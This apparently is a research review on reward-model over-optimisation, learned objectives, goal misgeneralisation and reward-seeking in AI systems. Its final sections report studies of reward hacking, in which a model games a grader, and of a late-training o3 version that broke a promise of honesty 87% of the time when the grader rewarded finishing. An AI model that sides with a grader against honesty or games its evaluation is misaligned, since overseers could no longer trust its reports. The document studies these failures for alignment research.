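Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people as the standard. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised responses against a smaller model and used the gold model to measure the quality of those responses.

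They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting quality at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 samples, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. When β is small, best-of-n therefore does little damage at the sample sizes people use. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

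Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smaller falls. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy began with better responses and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but peaked at about the same distance from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, the reward model could keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped helping. This fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation that quality fell, despite the light tails of the reward models they tested, probably because the errors depended on quality. The experiment's main weakness is that both evaluators were language models of the same kind, and a human judge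 might disagree with a reward model in other ways.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n. This can't be true for every kind of error, since independent, normally distributed errors never cause a fall. Recent experiments also suggest that a clear fall is less common than "inevitable" implies.

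Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on programming problems. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. Three others did worse than a random pick, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points when choosing from 32 programs. One of the three was a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues had tested, so light-tailed scores on general text give little protection when the task changes.

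Thirty-two answers are too few to reveal errors confined to the top 1% of scores. This may be why Yano and colleagues, who used 10,000 answers per problem, found more signs of trouble. But when Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each maths problem, none of the four reward models showed a clear fall when the question and answer were in their usual format.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted where limiting the search would help almost as well as a measure based only on the highest scores. But in a simulation where errors were larger for worse answers, quality fell even when the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

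Pass-or-fail tests of programs have a related limit, because they can pass wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied generating programs until one passes. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 71% of the programs that pass are correct, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem, where 1% of the model's programs are correct, only 9% of those that pass are correct. Extra attempts go mostly to harder problems, so a growing share of the programs that pass on later attempts are wrong. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The paper also found that a model's accuracy was strongly correlated with its rate of false passes, a result that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated on three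 programming benchmarks.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the highest achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K. In their theoretical model, it grows roughly as

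√(min(log M, K))

They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The predicted √(log M) dependence fitted the peaks well, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Either way, adding comparisons helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

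The theoretical bound covers any way of using the comparisons, including training a policy on them directly, so this limit isn't specific to evaluators. The experiments used only best-of-n and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning, not actual reinforcement learning.

### Robot designs and puzzle solutions

The same failure occurs outside language models. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied design problems in which building and testing each candidate is expensive. The learner gets a fixed set of designs with measured results, trains a network to predict those results, and uses the network's gradient to find a design with a better predicted result.

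In one task, 60 numbers describe the body of a simulated four-legged robot. The best of the 25,009 designs in the dataset scored 0.565. The researchers searched the learned objective for 128 promising designs, but the best of these scored 0.293 on average, so using the best known design would have been better. Learned objectives don't always fail in this way. On a task about superconducting materials, the same method raised the score from 0.399 to 0.518.

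Learned energies have *false minima*, where a wrong answer has a lower energy than the correct one. Oarga and Du warn that these can become a problem as more energies are added together, so they trained the sums further on complete solutions. In their experiments, however, more particles kept improving the results. At that scale, failing to find low energies was a bigger problem than finding false minima.

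### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to a trusted generator with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty also limits how much a good evaluator can improve quality. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the KL divergence is at most K, Aouad and colleagues' bound on the gain is σ√(2K), even with perfect information. For K = 1, that is 1.41 standard deviations.

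*Ensembles* combine several evaluators so that their separate errors partly cancel. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four evaluators with independent errors would raise expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each evaluator's error variance came from a mistake they all shared, averaging four would give 1.97, and adding more evaluators could not raise it above 2.05. Evaluators trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes, especially far from that data. In the robot design task, taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble raised the score from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the best known design. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and scoring.

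A *pessimistic* evaluator gives lower scores to outputs it has little evidence about. Trabucco and colleagues' *conservative objective models* learn to do this during training:

1. Start from a known design and take 50 steps uphill on the current learned objective.
2. Lower the predicted score of the design this reaches.
3. Raise the predicted scores of designs in the dataset.
4. Keep fitting the measured results.

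Steps 1 and 2 resemble the training of energy functions described by LeCun and colleagues, which raises the energy of the wrong answer that the model rates best. Under some assumptions, the method's average prediction for the designs it finds is no higher than their true average score. It was the only method tested that beat the best known design on all seven tasks, though ensembles did better on two of them. If the method is too pessimistic, it gives every new design a low score, and the search never moves beyond the designs in the data.

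Similar methods now exist for best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves selection, but in a model it describes as a simplified abstraction. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) sets the level of pessimism using the distribution of the highest scores. This needs no correct answers, but the scores alone may not show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a measure of the top scores' spread was a poor predictor of failures.

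Developers can address the evaluator's errors more directly by having people judge the outputs that the search has found, then retraining the evaluator on those judgements before searching again. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Retraining reduces errors on unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from independent noise. Each round needs new judgements, which may require synthesising a protein or building a robot.

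Limiting the search takes the fewest resources, but someone has to choose the limit. Gui and colleagues set it using half of their labelled data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations where the top scores were misleading, accuracy improved by about 9 percentage points compared with choosing from all 32 answers. Yano and colleagues avoid labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and assuming that the group with the higher mean is correct. Their rule stops sampling if the other group's scores vary more and sampling has passed the estimated n*. It improved accuracy and saved computation where over-optimisation occurred, but the assumption fails if the evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average.

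### When a direct generator is safer

More search helps only while the evaluator's errors stay small on the outputs the search reaches. Evaluators and generators are both likely to make more mistakes far from their training data. A rare generator mistake is unlikely to affect any single output, but a search can turn a rare scoring mistake into the usual result, as in the example with one worthless output in 1,000. A direct generator can therefore be safer on unfamiliar problems even if the evaluator is more accurate on average. With three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on programming problems, choosing a program at random worked better than choosing the highest-scoring of several.

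This advantage depends on how the generator learned. A policy trained hard against a faulty reward model may reproduce the reward model's mistakes in a single pass. Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with DPO and similar methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as training moved it further from the original model, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning involves no search for high scores, but a clone can still drift into unfamiliar states and fail there.

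## Whether evolution and training favour systems with an objective of their own

In the systems described so far, a designer decided to train an evaluator. Evolution and reinforcement learning select only for successful behaviour, but if objectives are compact and transfer well, either might produce a system with an internal objective.

### Creatures that inherit an evaluator

David Ackley and Michael Littman tested this in 1991 with a simulated world of plants, predators, trees and walls. Each creature inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates the creature's current situation and stays fixed for life. The action network chooses moves, and learning adjusts its inherited weights. A move becomes more likely in similar circumstances if it raises the evaluation network's rating, and less likely if it lowers the rating. Creatures with enough energy reproduce, with mutations,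 so evolution can shape both networks.

This should help because evolution gets very little information from each life. *Learning and evolution* explains that a creature's senses constantly supply information that shows only indirectly how well the creature is doing, and that evolution may be able to turn this information into a signal for learning.

In the original experiment, populations with both evolution and learning outlasted the others, but Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each kind of population 4,000 times for up to 2,000 steps. They also tested short lists of if-then rules in place of the networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out.

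| Population | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | not tested |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Neural populations with evolution alone did worse, though 2,000 steps may be too few for evolution to achieve much.

Adding evolution to learning gained the neural populations only 60 steps, and some of that gain may have come from evolution improving the action network rather than the objective. Learning without evolution gained 110 steps over fixed random networks, even though the creatures that learned had no inherited evaluator. Replacing the networks with lists of rules gained about 200 steps, more than either. The world's rules stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether an inherited objective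 would transfer to a world with different rules.

Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population for much longer. At first, selection mainly preserved the evaluation genes that made plants seem good. Later, it acted more strongly to preserve the action genes that made creatures approach plants from birth. Behaviour that each generation once had to learn had become innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. This fits the argument about transfer, because a creature whose surroundings never change has less use for an objective once it inherits the right behaviour.

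### Evolved rewards that differ from fitness

An objective that evolution produces need not match what evolution selects for. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define the best reward function as the one that gives a particular kind of learner the most evolutionary success across a range of environments when the learner spends its life pursuing that reward.

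Suppose an animal's only food in autumn is nuts, and cracking them takes months of practice. An animal that finds only eating rewarding has no reason to handle empty shells in spring, so it starves in autumn. One that also enjoys cracking shells will have practised enough to eat. Here, rewarding an activity with no immediate survival value produces fitter animals. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and for an external reward. Rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

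The extra reward for cracking shells complicates the claim that objectives transfer. A perfect planner with a long enough horizon would not need this reward, since it could work out that practice leads to food. The reward makes up for the learner's limited foresight by building in a fact about the environment, so it can become outdated, as a value function can. For example, if the trees stop producing nuts, the animal will go on cracking empty shells.

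### The compression argument

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known argument that machine learning could produce a system with its own objective. They call a network a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, and they ask when training would produce one. Their compression argument is that a task with many different situations needs a complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple networks. A short search procedure with an objective can produce the right action in every situation, so it may be simpler than a network that stores each action separately.

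The 10 by 10 grid gives a rough idea of when this would happen. An arbitrary table of moves takes 200 bits per map. Suppose a planning program takes 10,000 bits and the goal another 7. For a single map, the table is about 50 times shorter. Beyond about 50 maps, the planner is shorter, and for 1,000 maps the tables take 200,000 bits while the planner still takes 10,007. So, by this argument, we should expect a learned search only if training is varied enough that the search procedure is shorter than the tables it replaces.

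One objection is that search takes computation at every decision, and a long search may not fit inside a network with a fixed number of layers. Training that penalises slow answers would also discourage search, even if a search procedure were shorter to describe.

A system that doesn't search could also use short rules instead of a giant table. For example, someone who enters a maze through its outer wall and keeps one hand on that wall will eventually reach any other exit in it. This rule is shorter than a planner and works in endlessly many mazes without a map or a measure of progress. A set of such heuristics might cover everything in training. *200 cop in mi interpreting reinforcement learning* lists whether trained agents model their environment or rely on a set of heuristics as an open problem.

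*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned heuristics before it learned to head straight for its goal. The goal was a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the map in the rest. The agent began by moving up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Each policy performed better than the one before and had a higher estimated complexity, so going straight to the cheese was the most complex of the three by this measure. This result doesn't refute the compression argument, which compares policies that perform equally well, but it suggests that an agent may settle on a heuristic if its training rarely exposes the heuristic's failures.

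### The right skills and the wrong goal

Even an agent that acts as if it had a goal may have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a game in which it received a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end instead of collecting the coin. This kind of failure, in which an agent's skills transfer to new situations but it uses them to pursue an unintended goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

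The agent's training reward was correct, but "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. This is the same ambiguity that prevents an observer from inferring a unique reward from an expert's behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent had an internal objective, because a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles would produce the same behaviour.

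Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for more structure in such goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. Some agents had one target, such as a red cross, while others learned a second target after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which the agent had never seen. Although training had given the agents no reason to prefer one unfamiliar object to another, their choices were largely consistent. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used for fitting.

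A list of 24 scores can therefore summarise most of an agent's 276 choices, as expected if the agent has a compact objective. But a network that steered towards certain shapes without searching could produce the same pattern. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the agents' preferences also depended on their training history. They still preferred features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second target didn't share them. Reversing the order of the two targets could change the final preferences significantly. So an agent can have a compact and consistent set of preferences that doesn't match the reward it was last trained on.

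### How training spreads a trait

Researchers have recently borrowed mathematics from evolutionary biology to work out which traits reinforcement learning will favour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. If s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, then

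change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

provided that the score of any given response stays the same. Suppose half of a model's responses show a trait, and a training step makes those responses 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The trait's frequency rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. A trait that merely accompanies high reward spreads too, which Soubki and colleagues call *hitchhiking*. A trait that appears in no responses can't spread, however useful it would be.

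A behaviour's starting frequency therefore matters as well as its advantage. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each training batch updates a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. A behaviour found in 1% of responses gets one fiftieth of the update that an equally advantageous behaviour gets at 50%. The developers found that combining the two factors predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than starting frequency alone.

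These equations suggest another reason why varied training might favour a general objective. Suppose 1,000 training examples are divided equally among several tasks. Each example adds 1 unit of strength to a trick that works only on its own task, and 0.1 units to a general strategy that works on every task. With five tasks, each trick gains 200 units and the general strategy gains 100. With 20 tasks, each trick gains 50 and the general strategy still gains 100. Unlike the compression argument, this doesn't assume that training favours short descriptions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions both mechanisms as reasons why training might favour a single goal that applies in all contexts.

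*Physics of RL* studies a more detailed model of this kind, in which the general strategy is *reward-seeking*, meaning that the system reasons about what will earn a high reward and then does it. The alternative is to learn good actions for each environment without thinking about reward. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant. This result assumes that reward-seeking improves performance on average and transfers between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort a strategy takes. If a system needs the task-specific skill anyway, reasoning about reward as well may not be worth the extra effort.

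Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to test their arguments about why traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative. The team checked the framework on several models and training methods. Even if the framework correctly accounts for changes in a trait, it does not establish how large an advantage reward-seeking has in any particular training run.

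### Language models that aim at the grader

Unlike a model that has merely learned rewarded behaviour, a reward-seeking model should act differently if its beliefs about the reward change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

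They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader, which automatically scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
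|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a set of coding tests, the later version sided with the grader more on average, though the increase was larger on some tests than on others. Its sensitivity to the preferences of other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later version is not just better at absorbing documents.

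Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that a system acquired an objective in training and can apply it in new ways. The late version changed its choice when it learned something new about the grader, much as a planner changes its route when given a new map. But Højmark and colleagues measured how behaviour depends on beliefs, not whether the network contains a separate evaluator and a search. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

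A model can seek reward without *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. Such a model behaves as intended and earns full marks in training, so adding more training tasks won't necessarily remove its reward-seeking.

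### Whether values generalise further than abilities

Some alignment researchers argue that if evaluators are simpler than generators, an AI system's values should transfer further to new situations than its abilities do, because judging an outcome would be easier than bringing it about. This is more optimistic than the common fear that as a system becomes more capable, its abilities will transfer and its good values won't.

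Language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, and a reward model can be made by adding a single small layer to a language model. An evaluator can also handle uncertainty by giving unfamiliar outcomes a low score, whereas an agent that has to act needs to explore. Children also know what they want long before they can get it.

The small layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relies on everything the large network beneath it has learned. As with the robot designs, too much pessimism rules out anything new. The optimists also warn that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, especially if the policy is much more powerful.

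There is some direct evidence that trained values can generalise to new situations. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on many other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including improvements in subjects left out of training. Results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

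The main reply to the optimists is that an objective can transfer perfectly and still be the wrong one. If an agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end of a level, then the better this goal transfers to new levels, the more reliably the agent will ignore the coin it was meant to collect. A system can also understand people's values without acting on them. The late version of o3 had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and it still broke its promise 87% of the time.
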